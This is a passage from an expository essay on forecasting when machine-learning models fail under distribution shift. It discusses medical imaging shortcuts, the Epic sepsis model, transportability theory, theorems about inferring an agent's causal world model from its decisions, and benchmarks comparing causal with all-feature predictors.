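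A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for about 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

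To see whether this affected the diagnoses, the researchers drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC-ROC on both hospitals | AUC-ROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
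| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did on them. As the difference in how common it was grew, the network's scores rose on the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network was using the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

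The first COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of the same problem. In 2020 several groups trained networks on COVID-19 images from one source and images without COVID-19 from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Their COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the rest were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. A network trained on this dataset scored 0.992 on held-out images but only 0.76 on images from Valencia in Spain, where guessing would score 0.5.

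The researchers then looked for the features responsible using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. In one X-ray of a patient without COVID-19, they replaced the marker with one from a COVID-19 image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. They tried the same with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect.

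Testing a network at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam, almost as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If COVID-19 patients differ from others in these respects at every hospital, a network could rely on the difference and still pass the test.

The networks in both studies were tiny by 2026 standards, with about seven million adjustable numbers. A larger network trained on the same images could use the same shortcuts, though it might rely on them less. The simpler networks that DeGrave and colleagues tried lost just as much accuracy on new hospitals.

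### Sepsis as doctors recorded it

Data can also mislead because of how the correct answers were defined. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC-ROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

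*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC-ROC was 0.63. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them, or about one in eight.

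In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh attributed the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to the tool's training data. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, this trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. But clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and once they have acted they no longer need the warning. Singh's team used a definition closer to official ones and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

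Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. The gap between 0.83 and 0.63 therefore reflects more than a loss of accuracy at a new hospital, since the two groups also disagreed about which patients had sepsis and when. Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that nurses and attending doctors should use a higher alert threshold to reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would produce fewer alerts but would not change how the model ranks patients, so the AUC-ROC would stay the same.

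Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that this version uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and that each hospital trains it on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), which covers 227,091 hospital stays, reports an AUC-ROC between 0.82 and 0.92 at four American health systems. One would expect this from Singh's diagnosis, but Epic changed the definition, the training data and the type of model all at once, so the scores don't show which change helped. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and a low share of the alerts were right.

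### Who could have named the failures beforehand?

Hindsight may make all four problems seem easier to foresee than they were. Fokoué (2026) calls failures like the one DeGrave and colleagues found "predictable consequences" of learning from associations alone, but he already knew about that failure. Medical records depend on so many decisions that one of them can probably explain any failure afterward, and people may forget how many others looked just as suspicious beforehand. A fairer test is whether someone could have named the failure using what was known at the time, and how many harmless things they would have named along with it.

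The best example of real foresight is the work on COVID-19 classifiers. Researchers at the University of Washington suspected shortcuts because of how other groups had assembled their data, and then tested for them, according to the university's Allen School (2021). They didn't need to know anything about lungs to do this, because if all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, any difference between the sources predicts the label. The groups that built the classifiers in 2020 could have reasoned the same way, since Zech and colleagues had published their warning in 2018.

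However, DeGrave and colleagues were wrong about their second dataset. They built it entirely from X-rays from the Valencia region, with 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 others, and expected it to contain fewer shortcuts because the images came from one region. The network they trained on it scored 0.995 on held-out images but only 0.70 on their first dataset. The positive and negative images had again come from separate collections, and the X-ray beam had passed from front to back in 58% of the positive images but only 5% of the negative ones. The causal reasoning that had worked for the first dataset also implied that the second was likely to contain shortcuts, but the researchers did not notice that it applied, even though they knew the principle.

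The hospital shortcut was also foreseeable, because anyone who knew how common pneumonia was in each collection could have calculated the score of about 0.86 before training a network. Zech and colleagues added that calculation only after outside reviewers had seen their analysis. They also found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department ones without error. They learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

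In the asthma case, the doctors had the relevant knowledge, but nobody had asked them for it. Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts how the researchers showed them the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought about it and said the pattern was probably real, because most asthmatic patients had probably gone straight into hospital. In the 2015 paper, the explanation appears without the "probably".

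Epic knew how it had defined sepsis, and from that it could have predicted that the alerts would often come too late and would miss many of the patients whom clinicians miss, but not that the score in Michigan would be 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version scored from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic's training definition was the same for all these hospitals, so the definition alone can't explain the differences.

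### How many false alarms?

Any condition that makes doctors treat a patient more aggressively may look safer in the records than it is. The pneumonia dataset that Caruana and colleagues used in 2015 covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, eleven of which were existing conditions, such as diabetes, cancer and kidney failure. A doctor asked in advance to list the conditions that might look misleadingly safe could reasonably have named most of them.

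To see what the data contained, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that adds up separate risk curves for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so that people can inspect each curve. It matched or beat the other methods they tried, with an AUC-ROC of 0.857. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, as it had in the 1990s, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained the last two as well, but said this needed further investigation. Cancer clearly raised the predicted risk, although doctors presumably take it just as seriously.

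Cancer would have been a false alarm if the prediction had been that the model would rate cancer patients as safer than average, because it does not. But the model may well underestimate the danger of treating cancer patients at home, since hospital treatment probably saved some of them. The causal graph shows which way treatment biases the predicted risk, but not by how much. A hospital needs to know the size of the bias, because a small one would not lead it to send the wrong patients home.

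The same reasoning would have missed other oddities in the data. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because normal rates were recorded as zero, which nobody could have worked out from medical knowledge. In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) concluded that most data contain "unexpected landmines" and are much too hard to understand fully, so he prefers to build models that people can read and look for strange patterns in them. The asthma problem came to light this way, when people read the rule and then used causal knowledge to recognize that it was dangerous.

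A cruder warning is that a model will do worse at hospitals where it was not trained. Zech and colleagues made five such comparisons and found a clear drop in three. Scores also fell in the other two, both in Indiana, but there were too few pneumonia cases to rule out chance. The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in Indiana from its earlier test, but still scored highest there, at 0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks trained on one hospital each. Someone who rejected it because of its shortcut might have chosen a worse network.

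A warning about Epic's model for predicting which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly would have been close to a false alarm. Epic reported an AUC-ROC of 0.73 for the model, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives a combined figure of 0.70 from five outside studies. The combined figure for the first sepsis model is 0.65, well below what Epic had reported. A possible explanation for the contrast is that a hospital can record a patient's return without anyone having to recognise a disease, but this explanation also comes after the result.

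The warning about new hospitals also does not cover failures within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 X-ray classifier that scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution.

These cases can't give reliable rates of hits and false alarms, because most of them became well known when something went wrong. Estimating those rates would take controlled comparisons of causal and other predictors on the same data. The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. Checking how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia takes a few minutes, so it is worth doing even if it usually finds nothing. Removing all eleven conditions from the pneumonia model would do much more harm, because the model would no longer account for whether a patient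 has cancer.

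## How much causal knowledge is enough?

The doctors who explained the asthma rule could tell who would be in danger from knowing how hospitals treated asthmatic patients, without a complete causal model of pneumonia. Forecasters will usually have similar partial knowledge, of a few causal relationships and which of them may change. One branch of causal inference studies what can be concluded from such knowledge.

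### Marking what may differ

A selection diagram is a causal graph that describes two settings and marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between them. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) uses these diagrams to decide when a result from one population carries over to another, a property called transportability. A mark doesn't specify the form or size of any difference. Leaving a variable unmarked is a stronger claim, because it means the variable must get its value in exactly the same way in both settings.

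In their main illustration, researchers run a randomised drug trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the drug would do in New York, where they can only observe people. To see how the diagram matters, suppose patients fall into two groups, A and B. In the trial, 80% of treated patients in group A recovered, compared with 40% in group B. The treated patients were split evenly between the groups, so 60% recovered overall. In New York, only 25% of people are in group A, but 60% of those who already take the drug are. What share of New Yorkers would recover if they all took it?

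| What separates A from B | What differs between the cities | Calculation | Recovery in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | How old people are | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% | 50% |
| Language skill, which reflects age | How skilled people of a given age are | None needed | 60% |
| A blood marker that the drug changes | How the marker responds to the drug | 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% | 64% |

The data are the same in all three cases, but the right adjustment depends on what the groups are. If the groups are younger and older people, the researchers should adjust for New York's ages. If they are people with good and poor language skills, the researchers should not adjust, because language skill doesn't affect recovery and the two cities have the same ages. The overall result therefore carries over unchanged. The results for each skill level do not, because a New Yorker with poor skills is probably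 not the same age as a person in Los Angeles with equally poor skills. If the groups are low and high levels of a blood marker through which the drug works, the researchers need to know what levels New Yorkers would have on the drug. They can estimate this from New Yorkers who already take it, provided nothing else affects both the marker and who takes the drug.

A result is transportable if every pair of causal models that fits the diagram and the data gives the same answer. Bareinboim and Pearl provide a procedure that takes any selection diagram and returns the right formula whenever one exists, so checking whether a diagram contains enough causal knowledge is mechanical. Drawing the diagram is harder. The theory assumes that researchers know enough about both populations to do so, although Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that algorithms for inferring causal graphs from data might help. If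 a cautious researcher marked every variable as possibly different between the two cities, the diagram would assume they had nothing in common, and the trial would be useless in New York.

A classifier's accuracy can be transportable too. In the hospital example, covariate shift corresponds to a diagram in which x causes the disease and only x has a mark. Label shift corresponds to a diagram in which the disease causes x and only the disease has a mark. With the data already available, the accuracy works out to 78% under the first diagram and 63% under the second.

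Suppose that x is a symptom and the hospitals differ only in their instruments, so that the mark is on x. The accuracy is then not transportable. Of 1,000 patients in the second hospital, 500 are sick and 450 have x, but we can't tell from the diagram how many of those 450 are sick. The classifier could be right about as few as 50 patients, if all 450 are healthy, or as many as 950, if all 450 are sick.

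### When the answer is a range

A forecast that accuracy will be between 5% and 95% is of little use. But the forecaster might also know that the new instrument sometimes misses a sign but never reports one that isn't there. In the worst case, it misses signs only in the sick, which leaves 250 sick and 200 healthy patients with x, and the classifier is right 55% of the time. A selection diagram doesn't record this extra fact about how the mechanism changes.

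Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give a general method for calculating such limits. They start with a classifier, a selection diagram and data from one or more training settings. They then consider every combination of causal models, one for each setting, that reproduces the training data and keeps all the unmarked mechanisms the same across settings. The upper limit is the classifier's highest error in the new setting across these combinations.

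There are infinitely many such models, but when the variables have a finite number of values, considering some very simple ones is enough. For example, if a yes-or-no input causes a yes-or-no answer, only four rules can connect them: always yes, always no, copy the input, or reverse it. The hidden factors only determine which rule applies, so a model reduces to a list of probabilities for the rules. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the limit they get this way on the classifier's error is tight, meaning that no lower limit is guaranteed to hold given the same knowledge. For larger problems, they represent the mechanisms with neural networks and adjust these to make the classifier's error as high as possible.

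One of their examples compares three classifiers on an abstract set of equations, which can be pictured as a lamp with ten switches. The lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up, except that a hidden fault reverses it 20% of the time. A warning light is meant to show whether the fault is present. A display usually shows whether the lamp is on, but 10% of the time it shows the state of the warning light instead. The classifiers must predict whether the lamp is on without direct access to its state. The new setting differs from the two training settings in how often the switches are up and in the reliability of the warning light, which is almost always right in training but no better than a coin toss in the new setting.

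| What the classifier uses | Error in training setting 1 | Error in training setting 2 | Error in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and warning light | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Switches only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Display only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

(The equations themselves imply slightly different figures, such as 2% instead of 4% in the top row.)

The classifier that fits the training data best uses the switches and the warning light, and it becomes worthless in the new setting. People often advise relying only on the direct causes of the answer, because that relationship is the most likely to last. The switches-only classifier does this, but its error is 20% in every setting because it has no information about the fault. The classifier that uses the display does nearly as well as possible everywhere, even though the display is an effect of the lamp, because the display works the same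 way in every setting. The forecast therefore depends on which mechanisms stay the same, and the direction of the causal arrows doesn't determine that.

Jalaldoust and colleagues then searched for the worst new setting that their assumptions allow. They found an error of 90% for the classifier that uses the warning light. The lowest error that any classifier could guarantee was about 5%, which the display-only classifier achieved. A calculation by hand gives higher limits if the switches and the warning light can change freely. If the warning light were always wrong, the classifier that relies on it would be wrong every time. The display-only classifier could be wrong 10% of the time if the number of raised switches were always odd and the warning light always right, because the lamp and the light would then always disagree. It would still beat the switches-only classifier, but a search that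 misses the worst setting gives a limit that is too low to serve as a guarantee.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested the method on classifying pictures of handwritten digits by whether the digit is at least five. The digits are red or green, and the colour matches the answer in 90% of images in one training setting and 80% in the other. The diagram marks colour as something that can differ between settings. A classifier trained in the standard way had a worst-case error of about 95%. Classifiers from two training methods designed for changing conditions had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%, still worse than guessing. A classifier that saw the pictures in grey had a worst-case error of 25%. The researchers' method matched this by repeatedly finding the worst setting for a classifier and retraining it on simulated data from that setting. They note that the comparison is unfair because the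 other methods had no access to the diagram.

This is close to what the third clerk in the harbour office did. The forecaster gets both an upper limit on the failure rate and a failure mode, since the search produces a setting in which the colours are reversed. The method needs no data from the new setting, but it depends on the marks. If the forecaster had left colour unmarked, the same method would have given the standard classifier a reassuringly low limit. DeGrave and colleagues made a similar mistake when they expected few shortcuts in X-rays from a single region.

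A forecaster can sometimes do without knowing the function that produces a task's answers, if they know which inputs it takes in each setting and that the function itself stays the same. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a task with three digits as inputs. In the old setting the answer is the first digit minus the second, and in the new setting it is the third minus the second. (In both, the result wraps around at ten and is occasionally off by a random amount.) No set of inputs predicts the answer in the same way in both settings, so a search for stable statistical patterns would find nothing. But somebody who knows that both settings use the same function, and which digits go into it, can learn the function from old data and apply it in the new setting straight away. They could also predict that a system that learned the old rule will keep subtracting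 the second digit from the first, and will be right about one time in ten if the digits are random.

Without a diagram, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim build many candidate predictors from parts learned on the old data, then choose among them using a few correctly labelled examples from the new setting. Their guarantee assumes that the variables have no hidden common causes, and the number of examples it requires grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps in the new task. So if the task is short, labelled examples can replace much of the causal knowledge, as diagnosing 100 patients could for the second hospital.

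### An agent's unknown beliefs

These methods apply to a classifier that the forecaster can run on any input. An agent that chooses its actions in the light of what it believes about its situation is harder to predict, because two agents with identical records may respond differently to the news that something has changed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer can conclude from the record alone. They make three assumptions:

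- The agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever that model rates best.
- In the old environment, this model is right about the effects of every possible decision.
- The observer sees the decisions and their outcomes, including the measure of success that the agent pursues.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call tablets and injections. Patients come in five equally common kinds, two of which have blood pressure at level L.

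| Kind of patient | Blood pressure at L | Tablets work | Injections work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

Injections work for 60% of patients and tablets for 40%, so the AI prescribes injections. Suppose all patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at L. Nothing changes for patients who were already at L. For the other three kinds, the record doesn't show how well either treatment works at L. The AI could estimate that injections now work for anywhere from two to five of the five kinds, and tablets for anywhere from one to four. It could therefore rate injections anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than tablets to 80 points better.

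Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that produce exactly the same record in the old environment. In one, injections work for 80% of patients on the second drug and tablets for 20%. In the other, injections work for 40% and tablets for 80%. The observer can't tell from the record which model the AI uses or which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In a case like this one, where the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out tablets if and only if

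P(L and success, with injections) + P(L and failure, with tablets) > 1

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is 0.4 below the threshold of 1. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had already been at L, and that injections succeeded for 80% of all patients while at L and tablets failed for 50% of all patients while at L. The sum would be 1.3. Injections would then work for at least 80% of patients on the second drug and tablets for at most 50%, so the AI would certainly choose injections. When the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half the patients were already at L. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to interventions that bring about something already common.

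Weaker assumptions make the limits looser. If the AI's beliefs about the old environment can be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities), it could rate injections up to 55 points worse, instead of 40. The limits also loosen if the AI pursues its own idea of health, which usually but not always matches the measure that the observer sees. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however long the record is. Observing the AI in several environments tightens the limits, and so does knowing some of the causal structure, such as a variable that accounts for everything blood pressure and recovery have in common.

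The observer in this case could know everything about the patients and still be unable to predict a failure. Suppose injections work for 80% of people on the second drug and tablets work for 20%. An AI with the wrong model will prescribe tablets, and most of its patients will not recover. With a causal model of the task, the observer can tell that prescribing tablets would be a failure, but not whether the AI will prescribe them.

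### What a robust agent must have learned

If an agent is known to decide well under a wide range of changes, its beliefs can't be far from the truth. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves a version of this for an agent that knows what has changed in its environment and must decide without further training. If the agent's decisions are always the best available, an outsider can use them to reconstruct an exact causal model of every variable that affects how well the agent does, including variables the agent never sees.

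The reconstruction looks for the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the harbour office has an agent that decides whether to issue a storm warning, and its goal is to be right as often as possible. To keep things simple, the agent gets no readings. We tell it only that somebody will set the air pressure to low with probability q and will otherwise prevent the storm. Low pressure brings a storm 80% of the time, so the chance of a storm is 0.8q. The agent should issue a warning when this exceeds 0.5, which happens when q exceeds 0.625. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.625 can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80%.

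If we set the needle to low instead of the pressure, the chance of a storm stays at 20%, so a good agent never warns, whatever q is. An agent that believed the needle drives the weather would expect a storm 67% of the time and would start warning at about q = 0.75. We can therefore use the agent's answers to distinguish two causal graphs that we could not tell apart from ten years of the office's records.

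The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as a storm warning does not affect the storm, though Richens and Everitt, who wrote the paper, expect the result to extend beyond such cases. It also assumes that the best decision depends on what the environment is like, and it excludes rare cases in which a variable's influence happens to make no difference to the expected outcome. Most importantly, the changes must include interventions on every relevant variable and random mixtures of those interventions. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the reconstructed probabilities are approximate and the graph may miss weak causal links. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, called regret, when it is small.

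Bareinboim and Pearl's theory describes what follows if all of a learner's background knowledge takes the form of a causal diagram, so it can't show that a learner with other kinds of knowledge would need one. Richens and Everitt accept that other built-in tendencies of neural networks may be enough to do well in many real tasks, but they show that no such tendency lets an agent do well under all these changes without also learning the causal model.

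A later paper looks at agents that face new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the state and receives goals with up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine the probability P of every transition, to within

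√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle 51-step goals gives the probability to within about 0.11. With 501-step goals, the error is at most about 0.03.

Here too, the method is to offer a choice. A competent repair robot that has to either fix a machine or fetch an engineer will attempt whichever is more likely to work, so its first move shows which one that is. An observer can narrow down the probabilities by varying the two options. For example, the observer could ask a robot to make a sticky door open either more than 30 times in 100 attempts or at most 30 times, and then change the number 30 until the robot's choice switches. Goals that involve more attempts give more precise estimates, for the same reason that 500 coin tosses give a better estimate of a coin's bias than 50.

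The agent must plan ahead, because Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action, even perfectly. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

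An agent that can handle new goals may know less about causes than one that can handle new environments. If two features of the environment always change together from one step to the next, the agent can plan without knowing which affects the other. If somebody intervened on one of them, it would need to know this.

Both theorems assume that the agent knows which goal or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work this out from experience. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction that looks the same in two towns, but the depot is to the left in one and to the right in the other. If the robot does well in both towns, its memory at the junction must differ between them. This proves only that the robot distinguishes the towns. To recover how each town works from the robot's memory, Yamin and colleagues also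 need to assume that the memory can be used to predict the results of many additional test goals.

### From the agent to the forecaster

These theorems concern what an agent must have learned. They don't prove that a forecaster needs a causal model to predict the agent's failures. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan.

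The theorems also assume that the agent makes few serious mistakes under the changes in question, which leaves few serious failures to predict. They guarantee nothing about what an agent has learned if it fails badly under some of those changes.

The 2024 theorem implies that an agent that could not have learned the right causal model must do badly under some change. Richens and Everitt apply this to a system trained only on records of inputs and answers. Such records usually aren't enough to determine whether the inputs cause the answers or the other way round, so without further information, no training method can guarantee good decisions under every covariate shift and label shift. A forecaster can therefore predict that the system will fail under at least one of those shifts, but finding which one takes more work, and the system may never encounter it in use.

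Extracting the agent's model is also hard without causal knowledge of the task. The forecaster has to get the agent's decisions under a great many changes and already know that those decisions are good. Checking them usually means finding out what would really happen under each change, which is the knowledge the forecaster was missing. Without the check, the method still returns a set of probabilities, but they may describe the agent's mistaken beliefs instead of the world.

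Knowing those mistaken beliefs could itself be useful. The medical AI's observer wanted to know what the AI believed about tablets and injections, whether or not it was true. Richens and colleagues show that a version of their method recovers an agent's own model if the agent acts consistently on it, even when the model is wrong. An observer who also had a causal model of the task could compare the two and look for changes under which they lead to different decisions. But if the observer can ask the AI what it would prescribe to a patient on the second drug, one question is enough to learn its choice, and the observer needs the causal model only to judge whether that choice is a mistake.

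## Do causal models predict failure better on real data?

The theory so far applies when somebody knows which mechanisms will stay the same. With real data people rarely know this, and many instead follow the rule of thumb that a system should rely only on the causes of the answer. Nastl and Hardt tested this rule in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) and found no dataset on which it led to a more accurate system.

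### Causes only, or everything?

Nastl and Hardt used sixteen tasks based on tables of data about people, such as predicting who has diabetes, who is unemployed and who will die in hospital. Most came from TableShift, a public collection that divides each table into groups that differ in some natural way, such as by race in the diabetes task. They trained each model on some groups and tested it on the others.

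For each task, the researchers sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. The diabetes task has 25 features, which they classed as follows:

- Four are causal, meaning that they almost certainly affect the answer and that an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. These are education, past smoking, sex and marital status.
- Seventeen are "arguably causal". This group contains the first four and adds features whose role is uncertain or runs both ways. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for instance, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight.
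- Six are anti-causal, which means that diabetes affects them. High blood pressure and heart disease are examples.

They then trained about 42,000 models. In all sixteen tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups.

The causal models also didn't make up for their lower starting accuracy by losing less of it on the new groups. In seven tasks the drop was clearly smaller for the models with all features. The model with causal features had the smaller drop only on hospital mortality, and it did so by giving every patient the most common answer.

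Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *When Shift Happens*, using TableShift tasks and the same groups of features. The table gives their average accuracies for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

| Features used | Accuracy in familiar groups | Accuracy in new groups | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
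| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

The causal models did worse mostly because their features were chosen too strictly. Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of the 7,491 features in the hospital mortality task as causal, and in seven of the sixteen tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer. Models using the broader set of arguably causal features performed almost as well as those using all the features. When Reddy and colleagues used a simple neural network instead of XGBoost, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set in the new groups (73.8% against 73.3%), but they chose their models' settings at random, while Nastl and Hardt tuned theirs.

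Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than always giving the most common answer, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new groups. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new groups in all five tasks.

On ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly, some smaller sets of features did beat the full set in the new groups. All of these sets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though it is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt could not explain why removing it helped.

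They also tried methods that don't rely on human judgement about causes. Algorithms that infer causal relationships from data usually found no causes of the outcome being predicted. One classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of their unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result. Five training methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary methods trained on the arguably causal features.

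### Replies from the causal side

The theory guarantees that a model using the answer's direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error, provided that the data include all of those causes, the causes produce the answer in the same way everywhere, and everything else may change without limit. Nastl and Hardt don't claim to have refuted the theory, but they doubt that real tables meet these conditions. They point out that social scientists don't expect causal relationships to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

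Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots for three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features labelled causal had changed most between groups in their relationship to the answer. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. Many non-causal features had hardly changed, so it is unsurprising that they helped. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some features or were missing variables that affect both the features and the answer. The class-size example suggests that the labels may instead have been right and the causes work differently in different places.

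They also constructed a case in which causal features win. The answer is

y = a·x + s·b·r + noise

where x is a causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, a model that uses both x and r does better. If s flips to −1, the model that uses only x does better.

Suppose there is a single r, b is 1, and x, r and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model with both features then has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the model with only x has 1 + s². These are equal when s is 0.5, so leaving out r reduces the error only if r loses more than half of its influence. This fits Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, in which causal features did best only after a strong shift. Although the paper calls r non-causal, r helps to produce y in this formula, just as x does. The example therefore shows the value of a stable relationship,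 whether or not the stable feature is a cause.

Reddy and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, which is hidden confounding. A confounder is a variable that affects both the inputs and the answer, and a hidden one is missing from the data. Age was a possible confounder in the example of the two hospitals, where younger patients could change how well the sign x predicted the disease. If the records omit age, a note about grey hair would help, because grey hair indicates age even though it causes no disease. If hidden confounders are common, a model that uses all the features has more of these indirect clues to them. When Reddy and colleagues simulated data with a known hidden confounder, adding such clues reduced the error.

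Their evidence that this happens in real tables is weaker. For eight TableShift tasks, they estimated how much the groups differ in the inputs, the answers, the inputs for a given answer, and the answers for a given input. All four differences were above zero in every task, which they interpret as a sign of hidden confounding. But in the task of predicting who receives food stamps, states with different incomes and eligibility rules would show all four differences without any hidden confounder.

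At least one of the estimates must also be far off. The total difference between groups should be the same whether one starts with the inputs or with the answers. For food stamps, the difference in answers (0.03) plus the difference in inputs for a given answer (0.13) is 0.16, but the difference in inputs (0.11) plus the difference in answers for a given input (2.12) is 2.23. For the sums to agree, the 2.12 would have to be about 0.05. Hidden confounding remains a plausible explanation, but these numbers can't show how much of it there is.

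One result looks more favourable to causal methods. In *CAFE*, Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a program that builds new features from existing ones, for example by multiplying two columns of a table. It first infers a rough causal graph from the data, then favours combinations of features that seem to be causes of the value being predicted. When the researchers artificially disturbed the inputs without changing the mechanisms, CAFE's performance fell a third to a quarter as much as that of the strongest correlation-based rivals. On natural shifts in American census data, where they trained on California and tested on Texas and Ohio, or trained on 2014 and tested on 2018, CAFE kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance. In two of these three shifts, one of the rivals did worse than a model using the raw features.

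This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt, because CAFE never discards the non-causal features. It uses the graph as an initial guide to which features matter, and can override it if other features work better on held-out data. The artificial test also meets the condition under which causal features should, in theory, do well. The natural test is better evidence, but it covers only three shifts, and its graph assumes no hidden confounders.

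### Which shifts do real tables have?

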